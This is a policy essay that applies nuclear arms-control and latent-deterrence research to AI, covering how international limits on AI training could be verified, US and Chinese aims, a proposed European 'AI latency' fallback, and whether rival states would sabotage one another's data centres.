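Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet rivals have managed to limit only some technologies. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) attributes this to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. When it is low, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The same access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when integration is high.

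States can limit a technology most easily when military use is obvious and the technology is confined to a few tasks. If military use is hard to recognise but the technology is confined to a few tasks, they can usually rely on intrusive inspections. If military use is obvious but the technology is widespread, spying or restricted visits are usually enough. When military use is hard to recognise and the technology is widespread, states need close inspection but can't risk allowing it. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

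"Dual Use Deception" rates nuclear technology low on both distinguishability, meaning how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and integration, meaning how widely the technology is used across the military and the civilian economy. A 1963 US intelligence estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". But an inspector in a fuel plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no wider security fears and saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

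Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies but left out AI because it is not itself a weapon or weapon platform. They discuss it only in their conclusion, where they place it in the dead zone and predict that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges." The AI column below mostly applies their criteria to a case they did not code.

| Property | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
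| Physical appearance | One plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material | The same chips serve civilian and military users |
| Path of development | Shared until weaponization | Shared throughout |
| Deployment | A weapons effort can imitate peaceful fuel production | An army and a bank can run the same model |
| Speed of conversion | Faster as fissile material accumulates | Very fast once a model is finished |
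| Range of uses | Narrow, mainly deterrence and electricity | Very wide |
| Cost of each further use | High | Low |

AI looks worse than nuclear technology in this table, mainly because of the last two rows. But the evidence for the dead zone comes from only five cases: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. States banned biological weapons, though without any means of verification, and Vaynman and Volpe record no serious attempt to limit motor vehicles.

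Their prediction is also about controls on military uses of AI. A pause would forbid all training above a certain size, so inspectors would not have to distinguish an army's model from a bank's. They would still have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one, since both can happen in the same data centre.

A technology's civilian and military uses can also become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s both sides were putting missiles in underground silos, and satellites could distinguish them from space rockets. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries then reached agreements.

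*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors would see fewer secrets. This would make inspections safer to allow, but it would not make a model's purpose any clearer.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that technology alone does not determine whether states can agree to arms control. In a later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty inside a rival country, such as after a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

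### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

If inspections can prove that a state is keeping its promises, refusing them looks like an admission of guilt. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show why it may not be. Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Without discounting of the future, the monitored state will keep to a deal if:

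[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and S is the value the deal creates compared with no deal. G is what the cheat gains from being newly armed, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat stands to lose, weighted by the chance of discovery, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

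Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1, so the temptation is 3. If spies alone would detect cheating 10 percent of the time, the left side is 1.9, below 3, so the state cheats. If inspectors raise detection to 30 percent, the left side is 3.7 and the deal holds. Now suppose the inspectors also learn enough about the state's defences that attacking it would be worth 3 more to the monitoring state than having no deal. The monitoring state will then stay in the deal only if it keeps at least 3 of the 10. That leaves 7 for the other state, which lowers the left side to 2.6, and the deal fails.

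Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three historical cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq no longer had banned weapons programmes to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow him. The obstruction prolonged suspicion and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The most successful agreements of that period covered large warships, which spies could count from outside. The same problem arose in almost every Cold War negotiation between the superpowers.

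Iraq and Iran both obstructed inspectors, but only Iran was hiding a past weapons effort at the site in question. Obstruction is therefore weak evidence of guilt when a state has another good reason to keep inspectors out.

An AI developer would have a legitimate reason to refuse inspection, because an inspector with enough access to confirm what a data centre is training might also learn the methods behind the model or find a way to steal its weights. For the leading country, such leaks could speed up the rival that the agreement is meant to restrain. Gan's model of a pause counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the damage from exposed secrets, so it probably overestimates how many months one can hold.

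### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker thought verification looked "relatively tractable" for AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. With enough preparation, he argued, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had already managed. States would need ways to check what chips were doing without exposing private data, and an early inspection system that they could expand quickly.

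Two years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues worked through the details in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which had not yet been peer reviewed. They consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that each side had described its declared computing accurately and that nobody had undeclared data centres.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. If a data centre declared a small job but drew enough power for a large one, inspectors would have reason to investigate. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage.

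They think that each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, but that states could probably evade the technical ones until engineers solve a long list of problems. Baker's 2023 optimism therefore depends on work that is still unfinished. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reaches a similar conclusion, and predicts that whistleblowers and interviews will be critical if states need verification soon.

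If each layer had an independent 20 percent chance of exposing a violation, six layers would catch it 74 percent of the time and three would catch it 49 percent. The three layers that depend on people are not independent, though, because a small, loyal team that tells nobody would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Their combined chance of catching a violation would therefore be below 49 percent.

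*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is more hopeful about human sources. A hidden data centre needs researchers, hardware vendors and air-conditioning technicians, any of whom might talk, and undercover officers could pose as sellers of smuggled chips. The paper also expects plenty of whistleblowers, because states would sign such an agreement only if many people were already worried about AI. That is plausible for a company in California, but less so for a military unit whose members believe that the other side is cheating too.

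Human sources did expose Iran's AMAD Plan, but the inquiry took years, and a pause in AI may allow only months.

Some parts of AI development would stay hidden even from good inspectors of hardware:

- **The purpose of a training run.** The chips, the power bill and most of the code would look the same whether a model was meant for programmers or for attacking networks.
- **Unreleased models.** Outsiders learned that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper report, and a government laboratory would have far more reason to keep quiet.
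- **Better algorithms.** If methods became three times as efficient each year, a run that stayed within a fixed limit on computing would be worth nine times as much after two years. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors could verify such a limit perfectly without knowing whether it still prevented the danger.

AI work is deniable in principle, although a state could deny a large project's purpose much more easily than its existence. AI is in one respect more deniable than a nuclear programme, because it has no separate weaponization stage. An investigator might search a laboratory thoroughly and never find an equivalent of Iran's AMAD Plan.

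### Are Washington and Beijing hiding their aims?

Iran had a strong reason to deny its weapons work, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it to build a bomb. No treaty forbids advanced AI, and the US government has been open about wanting to lead in it. In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which describes a race for "global dominance" in the technology.

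China's government talks more about using AI than about building AGI. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, issued the "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. The policy's targets are for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and they do not include building AGI.

Some American analysts think Beijing is pursuing AGI. William Hannas and his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have documented state-backed research on general AI, some of it using approaches other than large language models. China's Politburo called for attention to "general artificial intelligence" in April 2023, and the city of Beijing adopted measures to promote it the next month. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have both named AGI as a goal.

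Sceptics reply that the Chinese term in those official documents can also mean general-purpose AI, such as an ordinary chatbot, and that company founders do not speak for the state. When the US-China Commission recommended its Manhattan-style programme in 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had shown almost no evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. Sceptics think China wants economic growth from AI that already works.

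The AI Plus targets do little to settle the dispute, because a government would want factories and hospitals to use AI whether or not it also wanted AGI. China's shortage of advanced chips would also push even a government seeking AGI towards adoption for the time being. A large share of those chips going to one state-directed training project would be better evidence. The public record shows laboratories and slogans but no such project, so the sceptics have the stronger case for now.

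The US and Chinese governments behave more alike than their statements suggest. Baker and colleagues note that legislators in Washington and officials in Beijing have both retreated from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind.

After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. The United States said both sides had agreed on the name, but China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The difference is equally consistent with a Chinese government that prefers not to advertise an interest in superintelligence and one that has little interest in it.

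The September announcements set up ways to communicate that don't require either side to open its data centres to inspection. Limits on training would require more candour from both governments.

Leading states could deny their AI work, but the case that they are doing so is much weaker. The United States publicizes its ambition. China stresses a different one, and no public evidence shows that this is a cover story. Companies often keep details of particular models secret, but companies in every industry keep secrets from competitors, and this is different from a state denying what it wants. A pause agreement would give a government that kept training large models a reason to deny it, because the government would be breaking a promise.

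## Leverage and attack: what a state gains and risks by stopping short

A government that denies wanting a bomb may still want its neighbours to know that it could build one. By March 1977, Yugoslavia already had reactors and a small reprocessing plant near Belgrade. That month, the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč said that whether the country started making a bomb "depends least of all on Yugoslavia", and warned that it would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it.

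Matthew Fuhrmann calls this latent nuclear deterrence. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of his book *Influence without Arms* (2024), he asks when it works. Many earlier scholars thought it didn't. Kenneth Waltz, for instance, believed that the mere ability to build weapons would invite instability.

### Three ways to deter without a weapon

To deter an enemy, a state must be able to hurt it, and the enemy must think the state might do so. The enemy must also believe that it will be spared if it holds back. Few governments expect an unprovoked nuclear attack, so a state with a finished arsenal rarely has trouble meeting this last requirement. It is harder for a state with an unfinished programme, because others may expect it to build the bomb whatever they do.

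| Mechanism | The threat | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | To build a bomb | The punishment is mild, and fails if a bomb seems inevitable | In 1961 Egypt's president, Nasser, vowed to get atomic weapons if Israel built them |
| Delayed attack | To build a bomb during a war and use it | The state may lose the war first | Japan, in a long conflict with China or North Korea |
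| Doubt | That it may already have a bomb | An enemy may strike early | Iraq in 1991 |

Iraq began a crash programme to build a nuclear weapon after invading Kuwait in August 1990, and hoped to have one by the following April. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, feared that Iraq might already have a bomb to use on his troops. The coalition attacked anyway and freed Kuwait four days after its ground war began.

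Delay is the main difficulty for a latent state. An attacker may not consider a bomb that doesn't exist yet, or may expect to win before it is ready. It may also care less about distant harm. If a leader discounts future harm by 20 percent a year, harm from a bomb five years away counts for only about a third of its full weight. Building the bomb is also expensive for the latent state, which can carry out its threat to build one only once.

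Fuhrmann argues that latent deterrence has a chance of working under three conditions. First, the state needs a working enrichment or reprocessing plant that its rivals know about. Second, the dispute must matter enough for rivals to believe the state would build a bomb over it. For example, when Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, nobody expected Japan to respond with a nuclear programme. The third condition is restraint: the state must convince others that it will stay unarmed if they leave it alone.

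The plant matters partly because other governments notice it. In the early 1980s Argentina and Belgium could probably have built a bomb in about the same time. Other governments worried about Argentina, which was working on enrichment, but Fuhrmann finds no sign that anyone worried about Belgium, whose reprocessing plant had closed in 1974.

### What the statistics show

Fuhrmann tested the theory on a database of about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. In a December 2024 talk on the book, Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, explained one test in detail. He took pairs of rival states between 1946 and 2010 and measured how similarly they voted at the United Nations. He then compared pairs in which one state gained a plant with similar pairs in which neither did:

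effect = (change in pairs that gained a plant) − (change in comparison pairs over the same years)

The subtraction removes trends that affect everyone. In an invented example, agreement rises from 50 to 56 in the first group and from 50 to 51 in the second, so the plant's estimated effect is five points rather than six.

*Reaping Rewards*, the statistical chapter of Fuhrmann (2024), finds that when a state became latent without racing for a bomb, its rival's foreign policy moved closer to its own by 8 to 12 percent for at least six years. When the state was racing, the two policies moved apart by 10 to 32 percent. The chapter also covers fatal military disputes, international crises and American troop deployments. Latent states that did not race had fewer crises, and those allied with the United States eventually received more American troops. Rivals of restrained states were also less likely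 to build nuclear weapons. States that raced had much less reliable protection and faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

UN votes are a weak measure of influence, because governments give up little by casting them and two states' votes can converge for many reasons. A state whose relations with a rival are already improving also has less reason to race for a bomb. Some of the benefit that Fuhrmann attributes to restrained latency could therefore come from the better relations that made restraint possible. His method removes fixed differences between pairs of rivals, but it can't fully account for relations that improve over time.

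Fuhrmann regards the statistics as secondary to his case studies. He coded what each latent state was doing, but deterrence depends on what its rivals thought it was doing, and officials in the same government often disagreed about that.

Earlier research was mixed. Fuhrmann's own previous work found preliminary evidence that latent states were less often the targets of military disputes, but Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark concluded in 2017 that "latency by itself provides few security benefits" and that it was no general substitute for an arsenal. Fuhrmann replies that such studies estimate one overall effect and don't identify the conditions under which latency deters. If restraint adds 10 points of influence and racing subtracts 20, a sample split evenly between the two would show an average loss of five, even though restraint helps.

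This is a reasonable answer, but only 33 countries have ever had the plants. Dividing them by intention leaves small groups, and the result depends heavily on how the researcher classifies a few ambiguous programmes such as Iran's.

### Enough to threaten, not too much to promise

Latency can deter an attack, but some governments have also used it to extract concessions, often from their own protector. According to *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018), American intelligence noticed in 1975 that several allies were doing this. At various times Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had demanded more military help or firmer defence commitments, and Japan had bargained for the return of Okinawa.

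In his 2023 book *Leveraging Latency*, Tristan Volpe of the Naval Postgraduate School argues that latency gives the most leverage to states with a middling level of nuclear capability. In the NPS Foundation interview *Tristan Volpe, PhD*, he describes the relationship as an upside-down U, with leverage rising and then falling as capability grows. A state with little capability can't credibly threaten to build a bomb, while a state that has nearly finished one can't credibly promise to stop, so others have no reason to offer it concessions for stopping.

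A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows why the peak is in the middle:

leverage = credibility of the threat × credibility of the promise

A state just starting out might score 0.1 for the threat and 0.9 for the promise, which multiply to 0.09. A state on the verge of a weapon might score 0.9 and 0.1, which also gives 0.09. A state with 0.5 for each gets 0.25, almost three times as much. According to New Books Network's *Tristan A. Volpe, "Leveraging Latency"*, Volpe puts the peak in leverage at about the point where a state becomes able to produce fissile material.

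Fuhrmann disagrees about what happens beyond that point. He expects a state closer to a bomb to have more influence, provided it shows restraint, which he thinks it can do by accepting inspections and avoiding work on warheads. The two disagree partly because they study different outcomes. A state trying to deter an invasion wants its enemy to think a bomb could follow quickly, while a state bargaining with a promise to stop needs the other side to believe that promise.

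An ally that depends on its protector for defence can threaten it only so far, because the protector can make threats too. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador wanted Seoul to understand that its whole security and political relationship with the United States was at risk. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976.

### Iran's hedge and the strikes of June 2025

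Iran is the hardest test of these theories. Its former president, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, once said that after Iran mastered the nuclear fuel cycle, its neighbours would draw the proper conclusion, and that "to attack Iran would be foolhardy". For some years he seemed to be right, because no state openly bombed Iran's nuclear plants. Iran did suffer sabotage, including the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged its centrifuges, and assassins killed several of its scientists.

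Iran also gained relief from sanctions by bargaining, through the 2015 agreement. After the United States withdrew, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021, within days of an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel. By mid-June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms at that level, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, hitting nuclear sites and killing military commanders and scientists. On 22 June American bombers dropped their heaviest penetrating bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired missiles at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

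A simple inequality describes the choice an attacker faces. Attacking looks worthwhile if:

s × p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the target would otherwise get the weapon, L is the attacker's loss if it does, s is the chance that an attack prevents it, and C is the cost of attacking. If L is 100, s is 0.5 and C is 15, attacking is worthwhile once p exceeds 30 percent. If C falls to 5, the threshold drops to 10 percent.

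Both sides of the inequality moved against Iran. Its growing stockpile raised its enemies' estimate of p. Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets had been Iran's main means of retaliation, and in October 2024 it damaged Iran's air defences. Hezbollah's rockets, rather than the enrichment plants, may have protected Iran in earlier years.

Fuhrmann had argued that plants like Iran's would discourage an attack because they were dispersed, partly underground and possibly accompanied by secret ones. His chapter gives Fordow, about 300 feet under a mountain, as an example of a protected site. The United States bombed Fordow eight months after the book came out. Fuhrmann had acknowledged that a military as strong as America's might manage such an attack, though, and his point that bombing cannot destroy knowledge still holds. The Pentagon estimated in July 2025 that the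 strikes had set Iran's programme back by one to two years.

The strikes also left other governments knowing less about the programme. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and inspectors could no longer verify where the highly enriched uranium was. United Nations sanctions returned in September, after Britain, France and Germany invoked a clause of the 2015 agreement. Iran had lost its working plants and most of what it had gained by bargaining, but it still had its expertise and possibly the uranium.

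Waltz argued in 2012 that an Iranian bomb would make the Middle East more stable. On that view, Iran's mistake would have been to stop short. But a dash for the bomb would have raised p much faster than Iran's slow accumulation did, and would probably have led to an earlier attack.

Volpe's theory suggests the opposite mistake. Iran had gone well beyond the middle of the curve, so its promises not to build a bomb had lost most of their value. Research by Fuhrmann and Kreps fits this explanation. They studied attacks that governments carried out or seriously considered against nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. The prospect of retaliation did not deter attackers, who were more likely to strike when they thought the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways.

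Fuhrmann's theory can explain the strikes as a failure of restraint. But the United States bombed Iran three months after its own intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a weapon. If restraint depends on what the most alarmed enemy believes, a latent state can refrain from building a bomb and still be attacked. The theory also becomes hard to refute, because any attack can count as proof that the restraint was unconvincing.

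A 2026 article in War on the Rocks follows the theory in naming Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as the states best placed to benefit from latency. All three are American allies, so it is hard to tell how much protection latency adds. Hedging helped Iran win a deal but later failed as a defence. Fuhrmann said in his talk that latency is a poor defence against a quick, overwhelming attack unless the state is within days of a bomb, which makes Iran's case less surprising.

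### An insurance policy for Europe

For a country behind the AI frontier, the attraction of latency is that it might protect against losing access to other people's models. Building a full European technology stack would cost an estimated $300 billion and take a decade, which Ward-Jackson and McBride consider unaffordable. They also reject simply adopting American models with nothing to fall back on. Their "AI latency" has five elements:

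- a publicly backed programme to adapt leading open-weight models and distil them, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. Singapore's SEA-LION programme, built partly on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, is their example.
- shared datasets, and enough compute in Europe for serious pretraining.
- engineers who understand every stage of the work, from preparing data to testing safety.
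- governments that regularly buy open-source systems and practise switching between suppliers.
- an agreed procedure for deciding when to build a replacement.

They don't expect all of Europe to agree, so they propose a coalition in which each member first has a national base, such as the company Mistral in France. In a crisis, a trigger modelled on Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, would start the build-up. Sudden export restrictions, diverging regulations or a disruption that cut off critical sectors could set it off.

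The proposal lacks most of what makes nuclear latency frightening. A Japanese bomb would endanger China, but an American supplier would lose little more than some sales to a European language model. Ward-Jackson and McBride still expect the proposal to deter. In Fuhrmann's terms, this could only be deterrence by denial, which makes an action less rewarding rather than punishing it. If Europe could quickly replace an American model, Washington would gain less by threatening to withdraw it.

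In June 2026, according to *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), the US government shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading model, over a weekend. Leicht writes that the government acted on domestic cybersecurity concerns and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, by Barczentewicz, describes a shutdown and export ban that also covered Mythos, a sibling of Fable with strong hacking abilities. Both are commentators arguing about European policy, so the episode is better evidence of the risk than of exactly what Washington ordered.

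Leicht thinks American officials did not seriously consider how the cut-off would affect allies. If he is right, latency would not have deterred it. Fuhrmann identifies the same problem of foresight in nuclear latency, but this case is a clearer example because Washington was not trying to coerce Europe.

The proposal works better as insurance. GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, had just come out, and Barczentewicz guesses that it was five or six months behind Mythos and Fable. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, that is a gap of six to eight points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5. He found that GLM 5.2 could do most of what he used American models for, with more supervision. A European coalition with enough compute could have switched much of its office work and programming to such a model without training a new one.

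In defence against hackers, however, a lead of a few months can be decisive, Barczentewicz points out, because attackers need to find only one weakness while defenders have to protect everything. The shutdown also disrupted Project Glasswing, in which defenders were using Mythos to find and fix flaws before weaker models could find them. If a fallback were built only after the cut-off, defenders would start behind, and the time needed to agree on a trigger would put them further behind.

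Leicht argues that if frontier AI proves decisive and the United States proves unreliable, a hedge is not enough and a country needs its own frontier model. He estimates that a coalition would have to spend about $500 billion over four years, more than half of it on some three million advanced chips and the data centres to house them. He admits that some readers will take this estimate as showing that the plan can't work. For now, he considers securing access to American models the better course.

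In a separate essay, Leicht warns of a subtler danger in models that trail the frontier. A government that has spent a few hundred million on a national champion may put off harder decisions because the champion reports good progress, and it may force businesses to use an inferior product. He is criticizing national champions in general, not the AI latency plan. He would keep a developer such as Mistral as a joint fallback for European allies, as long as it did not obstruct deals to import better models. Ward-Jackson and McBride want something fairly similar, and differ from him mainly on how much money and attention the fallback deserves.

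Sweden's experience supports Leicht's worry about money. Sweden could afford its nuclear option while civilian reactors paid for most of it, and the option declined once they stopped. European latency would similarly depend on companies and ministries choosing to use the adapted models even when better American ones were available.

### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Among the leading AI powers, the equivalent of the strikes on Iran would be an attack on a rival's data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argues that the great powers would use sabotage to prevent one another from gaining AI dominance. A state that feared a rival was close to dominance could spy on its project, corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb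 its data centres. Since every leading state is vulnerable to such attacks, the paper argues, each should hesitate to seek dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

Nuclear history gives the claim some support. Fuhrmann counts 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered a preventive attack on another's nuclear plants. Large AI data centres are also more exposed than Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant. They are above ground, they need a lot of power and cooling, and damaging one would not spread radiation.

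But an attack on a data center would often achieve less. A developer can keep copies of a model's weights in several places, and its researchers would still know how they trained the model. Training could resume elsewhere if enough chips survived. In the inequality above, s might be high for an attack meant to delay a training run by some months and low for one meant to prevent a rival from ever finishing.

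It is also unclear what would justify an attack. A nuclear strike is obvious, but from outside, a bid for AI dominance looks much like an ordinary commercial training run. A government might attack a harmless project out of fear, or complacently wait until its rival was too far ahead. Supporters can argue that this uncertainty makes both sides cautious, but it could equally tempt each to strike early, as Schelling feared states without assembled weapons would do.

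The greatest difference is the cost of attacking. Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 had no nuclear weapons when their reactors or enrichment plants were bombed. The United States and China both have them, so missile strikes on their data centres could start a nuclear war. C would therefore be enormous, and a threat to launch such strikes would be hard to believe. Covert cyberattacks are more plausible because the victim might not be sure who was responsible. That uncertainty also makes them a poor deterrent, since a state whose training run fails without explanation may not learn that a rival is warning it to stop.

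Sabotage is therefore more credible as a way to slow a rival than as a way to make it stop short of some line. A state that did stop would also need its rivals to know it had, and Iran's experience suggests that even a correct intelligence assessment may not protect it from attack.

### What an unfinished AI programme is worth

A latent nuclear state can get some of the influence of an arsenal without paying for one. An AI developer that stops short of a more powerful model gets its revenue and influence from the models it already runs. The United States could cut allies off from Fable 5 because an American company had finished it and was selling it. As a remedy, Barczentewicz wants Europe to host so much of the computing American firms need that a cut-off would harm American customers. Europe's leverage would then also come from something in daily use.

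Some leverage could still come from the threat to build. Leicht warns American exporters that if they don't offer acceptable terms, middle powers may try to develop their own frontier models, and the exporters will lose sales. West Germany and South Korea did something close to this with nuclear technology, but at a cost of $500 billion the threat is not very believable. Europe is at the low end of Volpe's curve, where a bigger programme would add leverage. The first two elements of AI latency, the public laboratory and the compute, would move Europe up the curve a little.

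The United States and China are at the other end of the curve. Either could credibly threaten to train a much stronger system, and in principle they might trade restraint for restraint. A promise to stop would be harder to believe, because neither could yet prove that a data centre was only serving customers. Stopping would also mean giving up the stronger system's sales and military uses, whereas Japan loses no electricity or exports by leaving its plutonium in storage.
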